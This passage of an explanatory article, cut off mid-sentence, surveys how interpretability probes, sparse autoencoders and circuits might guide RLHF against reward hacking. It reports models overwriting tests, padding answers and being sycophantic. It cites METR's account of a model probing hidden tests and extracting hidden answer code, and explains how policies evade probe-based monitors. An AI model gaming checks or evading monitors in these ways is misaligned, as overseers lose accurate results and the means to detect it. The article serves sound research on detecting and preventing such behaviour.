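# Using features and circuits found inside a model to guide reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how to tell whether this reduces reward hacking

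## Reward hacking, and what can be read inside a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores instead of worked examples. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. The method did much to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

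The scores only approximate what people want, so a model can learn to raise them without doing what people want. Researchers call this reward hacking. Older remedies work from outside the model, by improving the scores or limiting how far training can change the model. Newer proposals would correct training using signals from inside the model, drawing on interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. Researchers disagree about whether this removes reward hacking or only makes it harder to see.

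### The training loop

RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions fairly well. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Many thousands of these comparisons make up the preference data.

The next step is to train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The comparisons are all it learns from. If it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the usual assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

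P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A gap of two points then means an 88% chance that the person picks A. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The data don't include the raters' reasons. If raters mostly picked the longer answer because it was more complete, a network that has learned only to measure length will still fit many of their choices.

The third step trains the language model, which is now called the policy. The policy samples complete answers, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers wanted. The true objective can only be measured by a check that training does not optimise.

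A policy that chases the score freely can drift into text that no longer resembles anything the raters saw. Most versions of RLHF therefore charge a penalty for distance from the starting model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, a framework for diagnosing and repairing reward hacking, write the standard objective as the average of

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R is the proxy reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Take an answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand samples and the policy gives once in ten. Its log ratio is ln 100, about 4.6, and with β at 0.5 that costs 2.3 points of reward.

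The policy that maximises this objective satisfies π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, then with β = 0.5 the higher-scoring answer ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The formula depends only on reward and starting probability, so an honest answer and a dishonest one that match on both end up equally likely. Raising the penalty weight β weakens the effect of reward on both answers, and Beigi and colleagues note that such penalties often reduce performance.

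The algorithm that does the updating varies. Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples several rollouts for one prompt and scores each against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The advantage sets the size and sign of the update. A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

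Suppose a coding task gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for well-formed code, and four rollouts score 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now suppose that one of the two high-scoring rollouts solved the problem and the other tampered with the tests. The update reinforces both equally because both have an advantage of +1.

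The push towards the exploit is strongest on harder problems, where honest solutions are rare. If one of the four rollouts cheats and none of the others solves the problem, the rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the cheating rollout has an advantage of about +1.73. Once all four rollouts cheat, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal against cheating.

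In this example, a program gives the reward without using human preferences, so strictly speaking it is not RLHF. The loop is otherwise the same, and much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from this variant because cheating is easy to count when a program gives the reward.

### What counts as a hack

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the term a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Take a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies, and write J for the average return a policy earns. The pair of rewards is hackable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ with

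J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues also proved that this is very hard to rule out. If the set includes every policy that chooses its actions at random, with any probabilities, the pair is unhackable only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Hardly any designer has a proxy like that. The practical question is whether training reaches the policies where the proxy reward rises as the true reward falls, and scaling laws for reward over-optimisation are an attempt to predict this with a curve.

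Skalse's definition uses averages, whereas most experiments count individual answers, so the two can give different results. For example, a policy might at first pass the tests on 40% of tasks and solve those same 40%, then after training pass on 90% and solve 50%. Both averages went up, so the change is not a hack in Skalse's sense. Yet 40% of the answers now pass without solving the task, and most researchers would call each of those a hack. The usual measure, the hack rate, is the share of answers that exploit the proxy when the loophole is open. A model can therefore have a high hack rate even if it has improved.

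Unlike most honest errors, reward hacking earns reward. When a model misreads the specification and writes a faulty function, the function normally fails the tests, and training makes such errors less likely. But a faulty function that passes an incomplete test suite receives the full reward, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it was an honest error or a deliberate exploit.

Reward hacking also differs from learning a goal that generalises badly. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward had been correct on every training level, but the agent had learned a different rule that also earned it. A detector that corrects rewards during training would therefore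 have nothing to correct.

Length is the best-known hack of a preference-based reward. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model learns this correlation, and the policy learns to pad its answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained policies on a reward based only on length, and this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the supervised starting model. The result suggests that the RLHF policy was gaming the score and that the evaluation could not detect this. Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's incorrect statements, works similarly, and Beigi and colleagues list it with length among the common hacks.

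Programmatic rewards can be exploited in a different way. A coding agent works in a folder that may contain the tests as well as the code, and if the agent can write to that folder, it can edit a failing test to accept anything. The program that assigns the reward then records a pass. The training experiments on code use variants of this exploit because it doesn't depend on a rater's taste and is unambiguous once somebody opens the file.

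### Cheating on METR's tests

The problem has grown large enough to spoil measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary in June. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's news report on the result, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, describes the test suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take a person between a few minutes and a day.

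For this suite, METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In some tasks, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

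METR's estimate of the time horizon changes by a factor of more than twenty depending on whether it counts those attempts as failures or successes. If they count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. If METR discards them, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

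These figures come from tests of a finished model, so we can suspect but not conclude from them that a flawed reward taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. METR says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect the cheating rate. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review, and reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. If future models showed much less of this open misbehavior, METR writes, it could become *more* worried, because they might have learned to evade detection.

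### Features, probes and circuits

The two high-scoring responses in the GRPO example have the same reward, but the computations that produced them may well differ. Interpretability could help by detecting that difference.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, a few thousand in a model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer adds to the numbers in this list. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a second block, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the result. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations, written h, and anyone with the model's weights can record them.

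Most of the training studies use *feature* to mean a direction in activation space that tracks a concept. Projecting the activations h onto this direction φ gives a single number, φ·h, for how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter standard, requiring a feature both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. The survey treats the idea that concepts lie along straight directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

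The easiest way to find a direction is to train a *probe*. A researcher collects rollouts, labels them as honest or cheating, records the activations h at some layer, and fits a small classifier to predict the labels from h. The classifier is often a logistic regression, which computes a probability from w·h + b, and the weights w are the direction.

A successful probe shows that information in the activations correlates with the labels on data like the training data. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, points out that high accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information in its later computation. A probe for test-tampering may detect something that merely accompanied tampering in the labelled set, such as the mention of a file name. A correlation can be good enough for monitoring, but it is less reliable under training pressure,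 since the policy may be able to change the correlate and keep the behaviour.

Testing whether a direction φ has a causal effect on behaviour requires an intervention. In a technique called steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, h + αφ, or removes their component along φ, and observes the output. If adding the direction produces the behaviour and removing it stops the behaviour, this is evidence that the direction influences it. In the standard example, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that moves models towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only place where the model represents refusal, and may not capture the whole representation. A penalty on one direction could therefore leave others unaffected.

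Both techniques need somebody to choose the concept beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) drops that requirement. Its rationale is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them share, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. In the version that Beigi and colleagues use, the steps are

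f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), k)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line computes a strength for every dictionary entry, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from those k entries. Training brings ĥ as close to h as it can, and each column of W_dec becomes one feature's direction. A person or another model then labels each feature with a guess at what the texts that activate it most have in common. Even a well-labeled SAE feature is therefore only known to correlate with what its label describes until somebody intervenes on it. According to Barez and colleagues, many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory.

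A *circuit* is a set of model components, such as attention heads or features, together with the connections between them, that jointly produce a behaviour. It is supposed to explain how the model computes with information that a direction only locates. The classic test is activation patching. For example, a model might be given a short story in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". Researchers run the model on this story and on a version with the names changed, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. They repeat this for the other components and connections, then check that those that affect the answer can reproduce the behaviour when the rest are switched off.

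Doing this for every connection in a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used this method on models with 7 billion parameters and kept the 1,000 highest-ranked connections for each task. They supported the result with ablations, removing selected parts, but they describe the resulting subgraphs as summaries of attribution rather than complete circuits.

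Their results also bear on whether a circuit found before training still describes the model afterwards. They compared the language model Qwen2.5-7B with a descendant that other researchers had retrained to generate text by filling in masked words. The overlap between the two models' sets of connections, where 1 would mean identical sets, was 0.193 on the task with the repeated names and 0.008 on an arithmetic puzzle. These figures show that retraining can change a circuit almost completely. But this retraining was a much more drastic change than RLHF, so the figures are little guide to how fast circuits shift under an ordinary reward.

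Current circuit methods are especially poorly suited to studying reward hacking. As Barez and colleagues observe, most of them explain why a model produced one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Tampering with a test suite, for example, can take hundreds of tokens and several commands. Even a correct account of a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, since other parts of the network can compensate when researchers change one part.

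Most work described as circuit-guided training therefore uses probes or single directions, and little of it uses circuits in the strict sense. This is hard to see from the terminology. Naseem cites the same 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues for representation engineering, which reads and edits directions, and for the discovery of "toxicity circuits". Beigi and colleagues call their method a mechanistic decomposition of the reward, but it produces a list of SAE features with no connections between them.

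## Where an internal signal can enter training

Researchers can use a probe or direction that tracks reward hacking to choose the training data, correct the reward model, adjust the reward, screen out rollouts, edit the policy's activations or gradient, or add a term to the loss. The policy learns to evade such a detector much more easily at some of these points than at others. This depends on whether the detector reads the policy itself or a frozen copy, whether the gradient passes through the detector, and how much the policy gains from getting a lower reading without changing its behaviour.

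### Live and frozen readings

The detector's reading of answer y to prompt x is d(x, y), which ranges from 0 for honest to 1 for a hack. A live reading uses the policy's current activations. For a frozen reading, researchers keep an unchanged copy of the starting model, feed it the text that the policy wrote, and apply the detector to the copy's activations.

A policy can lower a detector's live reading in two ways while still reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, call the first semantic evasion, in which the policy writes the kind of hack that the detector already recognised poorly. The second is representation evasion, in which the policy shifts its activations so that the same text gets a lower reading. They measure representation evasion by drift, which is the live reading from the trained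 policy minus the frozen reading from the starting model on the same text. If a probe gives a hack a reading of 0.9 in the starting model and 0.3 in the trained policy, the drift is −0.6.

A frozen copy rules out representation evasion, because training never changes the copy's weights. It does nothing to prevent semantic evasion, and it requires an extra forward pass. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used a probe on a frozen copy to train models not to pad their reasoning. Scoring one coding rollout took about 319 milliseconds, compared with 533 for a comparable training update. The copy also receives only text, so if the trained policy settles on an exploit internally and writes nothing that hints at it, the copy may have nothing to detect.

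The interpretability company Goodfire also used a frozen copy in its work on hallucinations. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire researchers, the company hoped that the policy could learn to stop hallucinating more easily than it could learn to evade detection.

Wong and colleagues used a probe with fixed weights that read the live policy rather than a frozen copy. They consider this the most realistic arrangement for large training runs. Researchers could also retrain the probe every hundred steps or so to keep up with the policy. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) worries more about retraining. He expects it to produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all, whereas after training against a fixed probe, one can probably fit a new one. He presents this as an intuition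 that nobody has yet tested properly.

### Data and the reward model

The earliest place to use a detector is the training data. The operation is a filter:

keep (x, y) only if d(x, y) < τ,

where τ is a threshold. On preference data, for instance, this could drop comparisons in which the winning answer mostly flattered the user. The detector reads a model that exists before reinforcement learning starts, no gradient passes through it, and the policy gains nothing by evading it because the data are already fixed. But the policy writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, so it can still discover an exploit that the filtered data never contained.

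The reward model comes next. Its last layer usually takes a weighted sum of its final activations z, so that r = u·z + c. To stop a direction φ of length 1 from affecting the score, researchers can subtract its contribution:

r′ = r − (φ·z)(u·φ).

If φ tracks length, the corrected reward no longer rises with the part of length that φ captures. Another option is to attach a detector to the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to search for exploits in a frozen reward model while an auditor learns to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal representations.

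In both cases the detector reads a separate network that the policy can influence only through the text it generates, and no gradient flows back from that network to the policy. Training still strongly favours evading the detector, because the policy is optimised to maximise the corrected reward and can raise it by exploiting any remaining error.

A commenter on Nanda's post observes that a reward model of this kind is basically a probe, and that training against such models hasn't obviously harmed interpretability. This is some reassurance about frozen readings, but weaker evidence about live ones, where the policy can change the activations that the probe reads.

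### The reward

The most direct use of a detector during reinforcement learning is a penalty:

r′ = r − λ · d(x, y),

where λ sets the cost of a full detection. The reading can be live or frozen. No gradient passes through the detector, because the update for each rollout is its advantage times the gradient of ln π(y|x), and the detector affects only the advantage, which is a single number. The policy therefore gets no information about how to lower the reading. It has to stumble on an evasive answer while sampling, and training then reinforces that answer just as it would an honest one.

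In February 2026, Nanda said he did not know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients. Later experiments by Wong and colleagues show that it is possible. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. When they used a live probe as a penalty, the model first learned semantic evasion, then also learned representation evasion once hacking had become common.

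How much the penalty encourages evasion depends on its size and shape. Wong and colleagues compared a thresholded penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount when the reading is above a cut-off, with a progressive one proportional to the reading. Under a progressive penalty, even an honest answer gets a higher reward if its reading drops from 0.3 to 0.1, so the incentive to lower the reading persists. They also measured the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio had less reward hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but more representation evasion, though the second correlation was much weaker (−0.24 with drift).

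The detector's output can even serve as the main reward, as in RLFR, the method that *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies to hallucinations.

### How many hacks a detector has to catch

Arithmetic partly determines whether a penalty makes honesty the better strategy. Suppose a hack always earns 3 points. An honest solution also earns 3, but the policy finds one only 10% of the time, so honest attempts earn 0.3 on average. The detector either flags an attempt or doesn't, and we assume for now that it never flags an honest one.

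With λ = 3, a caught hack gets a reward of 0. If the detector catches 80% of hacks, hacking averages 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, twice the 0.3 average for honest attempts, one in ten of which succeeds. The break-even catch rate is 90%, because then one hack in ten also succeeds. With λ = 6, a caught hack gets a reward of −3. At the same 80% catch rate, hacking averages 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8, and the break-even rate drops to 45%.

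False alarms change the sum because a flagged honest attempt loses λ as well. If the detector flags 5% of honest attempts, then with λ = 3 honesty pays 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the detector has to catch 95% of hacks. With λ = 6 honesty pays nothing on average, and the break-even rate is 50%. In general, for a catch rate c, a false-alarm rate f and a solve rate p, honesty pays better when

c − f > (3/λ)(1 − p).

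A bigger penalty or easier problems therefore make up for a weaker detector. But a big penalty can also make useless answers more rewarding than honest attempts. With λ = 6 and 10% false alarms, an honest attempt earns −0.3 on average, while a useless answer that the detector never flags earns 0. Something similar happened when Wong and colleagues used a progressive penalty at twice the reward for correct code. 40% of runs degenerated into worthless answers, such as a function that returned its input.

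They did a similar calculation for their own coding task, which gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and subtracts 3 if the detector flags the attempt as a hack. They simulated a 90% accurate detector by flipping a tenth of the true labels at random. With this detector, a hack earns an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt earns more, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points at a solve rate of about 35%.

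Their real probe was much less accurate than this. It was trained on examples of deception from other tasks, and on held-out coding answers it caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of other answers. The difference between these rates is 0.41, below the 0.65 that the formula requires at that solve rate. As expected from this shortfall, most of the runs with this probe ended up hacking.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats the catch rate as fixed. Unlike random errors, a real detector's errors have a pattern that the policy can learn. A detector that exceeds the break-even rate at the start of training may therefore fall below it later.

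### Screening out rollouts

Instead of charging for a suspicious rollout, researchers can stop it from teaching the policy anything. Parekh and Goyal set both its reward and its advantage to zero:

r̃ = r if d < τ, otherwise 0

A = (r̃ − group mean of r̃) / group standard deviation of r̃ if d < τ, otherwise 0.

The screening that Wong and colleagues tested also gives a flagged rollout zero advantage, but leaves it out of the group's mean and standard deviation. Advantage Modification, a method other researchers tried on coding tasks, changes the advantage too.

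The earlier group of four rollouts, with an honest solution and a hack at 3.5 points and two failed attempts at 0.5, shows how these differ from a penalty. If the detector flags only the hack, the advantages are:

| | Honest solution | Hack | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3 points | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward and advantage set to zero | +1.71 | 0 | −0.45 |
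| Screened out of the group | +1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |

Only the penalty directly makes the hack less likely. An undetected hack gets +1.00 under all three methods, so evading detection gains 1.58 under the penalty and 1.00 under the other two. The detector can be live, as in Wong's experiments, or frozen, as in Parekh and Goyal's. Either way, no gradient passes through it.

In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, screening with a live probe eliminated representation evasion, which fits the weaker incentive, but some runs still learned to hack through semantic evasion. Screening also failed for reasons unrelated to evasion, as four out of ten runs learned to hack even when screened with the true labels. Those labels counted an answer as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and did not solve the problem. Correct answers that also overwrote the tests stayed in and earned full reward,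 so nothing discouraged the overwriting.

### Activations, gradients and the loss

The other entry points are inside the network. Researchers can steer the policy during training, either by adding a multiple of a direction φ to its activations or by removing their component along φ. If φ has length 1, removal is

h′ = h − (φ·h)φ.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes directions from the activations of the policy being trained, and preventative steering adds them. In both, the gradient flows through the edited activations. Neither method uses a detector score that the policy could learn to lower. But if the behaviour still earns reward, training can rebuild the concept along a direction that the edit does not affect.

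Nanda gives a rule for when this is likely. If the model has another, acceptable way to earn the reward, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than that alternative is to learn. This is encouraging when the data fit a good rule and a bad rule about equally well, but less so on hard coding problems, where the honest alternative usually earns no reward.

The same projection can go into the backward pass. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, then

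g′ = g − (φ·g)φ

removes the part of the update that would strengthen φ. Here too the direction belongs to the live policy and there is no score to game, although the policy still profits from any route around the projection. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* states that this simple version eventually fails when the data call for the concept, because the model finds another way to express it, and that other algorithms can select which parts of an update to keep.

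The last option puts the detector into the loss itself:

L′ = L + λ · d(h).

This reading has to be live, meaning computed from the policy's own current activations, because a frozen copy's activations for a given answer don't depend on the policy's weights, and the added term would have no gradient. The gradient of a live reading passes through the detector. For a linear reading w·h + b, the derivative with respect to h is w, so every update contains the exact direction in which to shift the activations. If w has length 1, shifting the activations 2 units along that one direction, out of a few thousand, lowers the reading by 2, and the hack can stay as it is. Evasion is easier here than at any other entry point. Goodfire confirms that in naive versions the probe loses its effectiveness and the behaviour remains.

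### One probe in four roles

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) compares several uses of a single probe. It is an unreviewed student report for Stanford's course CS224R. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The task was Countdown, which asks for an equation that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program checks the answers.

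The probe was a logistic regression that used the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect rollout, it ranked the correct one higher about 98% of the time.

On 406 held-out problems, choosing whichever of 16 rollouts had the highest reading of the internal signal raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried using the signal for steering, by adding its direction to the activations in 97 partly finished rollouts, but the effect on accuracy was not measurably different from that of a random direction.

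When the probe's reading was the only reward, the average reading rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while accuracy on the training rollouts fell from 57.2% to 32.1%. On held-out problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell by 31 percentage points. In a second run from an earlier checkpoint, every rollout came to include several stock features of careful reasoning, such as the phrase "step by step", whether or not the equation was right. The probe had learned to associate these features with correct answers.

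The fourth role was as a baseline, the amount subtracted from each reward to make updates less noisy:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of dⱼ over the other rollouts in the group.

The reward r still comes from the checking program. Rollout i cannot change the probe's readings on the other rollouts, so subtracting those readings leaves the average update the same, and the policy gains nothing by raising the probe's reading. Yeung and Ramaswamy call this use safe based only on that argument, since they wrote the code but never ran the experiment.

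They did test two compromises, and training collapsed in neither. The first multiplied the program's score by the probe's reading, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The second trained on the four rollouts out of eight with the highest readings. First-answer accuracy was 2.8 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, than with ordinary training, but neither gain was significant when they counted one rollout per problem.

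Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the less "gradient access" a policy has to a probe, the better the outcome. The term is misleading, because no gradient passed through the probe in any of these runs. The runs differed in how much the probe's reading counted towards the update and in whether a verifier also contributed to it. The run that failed was the one without a verifier, so the result is a strong warning against replacing a verifier with a probe, but much weaker evidence about adding a probe-based penalty to a verifier's reward. The runs also didn't test a truly frozen copy, because the model that the probe read was updated to the latest checkpoint each round.

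## Finding and repairing what a reward model wrongly pays for

A reward model is easier to analyze than the policy it trains because it outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. If part of the network adds points for length, researchers can in principle find that part, measure how much it adds and remove it before a policy learns to exploit it, though finding the right part is the main difficulty.

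### Splitting a score into parts

The idea starts from writing the reward for an input x, meaning a prompt together with an answer, as a sum:

R(x) = Σ wᵢaᵢ(x) + ε(x).

Here aᵢ(x) is how active part i is, wᵢ is how many points it adds per unit of activity, and ε(x) is the score the listed parts don't explain. Suppose one answer scores 5, with 3 points from a part that tracks correctness, 1.5 from a part that tracks length and 0.5 unexplained. A shorter answer to the same prompt gets only 0.2 from the length part and the same amounts from the other two sources, so it scores 3.7. The two answers are equally correct, and the 1.3-point gap comes entirely from length.

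Researchers can choose what to count as a part. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for interpreting reward models, mainly uses the attention blocks and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Each block adds its output to a running list of numbers, and the last step takes a weighted sum of that list with weights w. Apart from a final normalisation step, the score therefore splits exactly into one term per block:

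r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·attnₗ + w·mlpₗ) + b,

where h₀ represents the input before the first layer and l counts the layers. Each term is the block's attribution.

Attribution measures what a block adds directly to the final sum. It leaves out the block's effect on later blocks, so it doesn't show how much the score depends on the block. Researchers can test that dependence with activation patching. They replace one block's activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected answer and record how much the score changes.

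Nadaf compared the two methods on Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two public reward models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each. The largest attributions were concentrated near the end of the network. In each of three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness), the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 answer pairs. Patching ranked the 64 blocks very differently, with an average rank correlation between the methods of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM (1 would mean the same order). On one Skywork pair, the last MLP had an attribution of 5.6 points but almost no effect when patched, while patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.3 points.

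Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate for a missing late block, whereas nothing can make up for a missing early one. That is hard to accept for the last MLP, since no later block remains to compensate. Perhaps the last MLP adds about the same amount to both answers' scores, so swapping its activations changes little. The 30-point effect is also doubtful because it is almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in that category. The swap may simply have garbled the input to every later layer. Nadaf also patched only one pair per category in each model, and acknowledges that the individual figures are only point estimates. Still, anyone who chooses which part to remove by attribution alone should expect to choose wrongly some of the time.

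Single directions raise similar problems. For six concepts, Nadaf derived a direction from contrasting texts, added multiples of it to Skywork's activations and measured the score. The score changed almost perfectly linearly with the amount added. Each unit of "agreement" raised it by about 1 point, and each unit of "verbosity" by 0.91. For all six concepts, the slope is about 2.9 times the cosine between the direction and w, as we would expect if the added vector passed straight through to the final sum. The intervention may therefore have added little to what the cosines already showed, even though such a linear relationship looks like strong causal evidence.

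The labels are also doubtful. "Confidence" and "hedging" are close to opposites, yet both directions raised the score. When Nadaf tested Skywork on two pairs of answers, the model scored the sycophantic ones well below the alternatives. With so few pairs this is weak evidence, but removing the "agreement" direction might do nothing about sycophancy. Nadaf proposes editing the final weights this way and training a policy against the edited model, but has not run the experiment. The library can also split the score by sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which Nadaf leaves for future work too.

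### Circuit-Aware Reward Training

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (CART; Liu, 2025) proposes repairing a reward model circuit by circuit. It is one of the few proposals in this area that use circuits in the strict sense, with a causal test for each one, but it is a position paper without experiments.

Liu's hypothesis is that reward hacking comes from rare inputs. A reward model sees many ordinary comparisons during training and few unusual ones, so the circuits that handle unusual inputs remain undertrained. A policy searching for reward then drifts towards those inputs, where the scores are least reliable. Liu supports this with a bound:

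error on rare inputs ≤ error on common inputs + C·√(K·log(1/δ)) / √N + β·Div.

K is the number of circuits that specialise in rare inputs, N is the number of rare training examples, and Div measures how differently the circuits for rare and common inputs behave. C and β are constants, and δ is presumably the probability that the bound fails. Collecting four times as many rare examples would halve the middle term. Liu gives no proof of the bound and no formula for Div. Liu also infers from the bound that error rises with the number of specialised circuits, which doesn't follow because an upper bound can rise while the error stays the same.

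CART first looks for neurons that respond differently to rare and common inputs. For neuron j it computes

Δⱼ = average activation on rare inputs − average activation on common inputs.

Neurons with a large positive or negative Δ become candidates. CART groups candidates whose activations carry more information about each other on rare inputs than on common ones, then patches each group to check that it affects the reward. Patching is slow; Nadaf's library took about 30 minutes on one data-centre GPU to patch all 64 blocks for a single pair.

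The next step ranks the circuits by how easily a policy could exploit them:

Vuln = α(1 − consistency) + β · sensitivity + γ(1 − coverage).

Consistency measures how similar a circuit's activations are across rare inputs with similar meanings. If the activations are 1, 1, 0 and 0, each is 0.5 from the mean. Dividing that distance by the largest activation, 1, gives 0.5, so the consistency is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Sensitivity is the largest change in reward that a small disturbance of the circuit can cause, averaged over rare inputs. Coverage is the share of rare inputs that activate the circuit.

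With equal weights of one third, a circuit with consistency 0.9, sensitivity 0.2 and coverage 0.8 gets (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.17. One with consistency 0.5, sensitivity 0.6 and coverage 0.3 gets (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.60, so CART would repair it first. The choice of weights matters because consistency and coverage are fractions, but sensitivity is in reward units, and Nadaf found that Skywork's and ArmoRM's reward scales differ by about two orders of magnitude. With the same weights, sensitivity could dominate the score for one model and barely affect it for the other.

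Liu then proposes four interventions. The first generates variations x̃ of rare inputs that activate the vulnerable circuits as strongly as possible, and trains the reward model on them with the loss

L_aug = average of (R(x̃) − ỹ)²,

where ỹ is the correct reward. The second penalises circuits whose activation varies across rare inputs:

L_circuit = λ · Σ Var[a_c(x)].

The third phases in the rare examples gradually:

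L_prog = average of min(1, ηt) · (R(x) − y)² over rare inputs,

where t is the training step. With η = 0.001, a rare example has a tenth of its full weight at step 100 and all of it from step 1,000. CART adds these three losses to the ordinary one. The fourth intervention combines several reward models into a weighted average, R = Σ αₖRₖ, and chooses weights that sum to 1 and minimise the squared error on rare inputs.

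Two of the plan's losses and its choice of ensemble weights require a correct reward for every answer, but preference data only record which of two answers was preferred. Liu does not explain where the correct rewards would come from.

Liu also writes that "high consistency indicates exploitable uncertainty," but the formula raises the vulnerability score when consistency is low. Reversing that term would raise the first circuit's score in the example from 0.17 to 0.43 and leave the second at 0.60. Liu probably intended the formula as written, since Liu elsewhere describes undertrained circuits as inconsistent. But many familiar hacks depend on the reward model being consistent. A circuit that reliably adds points for length could have high consistency and high coverage, like the first circuit, in which case CART would leave it until last.

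The variance penalty could stop a circuit from making useful distinctions. Suppose a circuit recognises correct answers in a rare language, with an activation of 2 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, its variance is 1. The penalty would push this variance towards zero, at which point every answer would get the same activation and the distinction would be lost. Consistency is a matter of how a circuit responds to inputs with similar meanings, but the penalty as written covers all rare inputs, including those the circuit should tell apart.

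### Outliers in a compressed representation

A different approach is to limit how much the reward model can record about an answer in the first place. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model with an information bottleneck. The model turns each answer into a list of numbers s with some random noise, and a small second network computes the reward from s alone. For a comparison in which answer A beat answer B, training maximises

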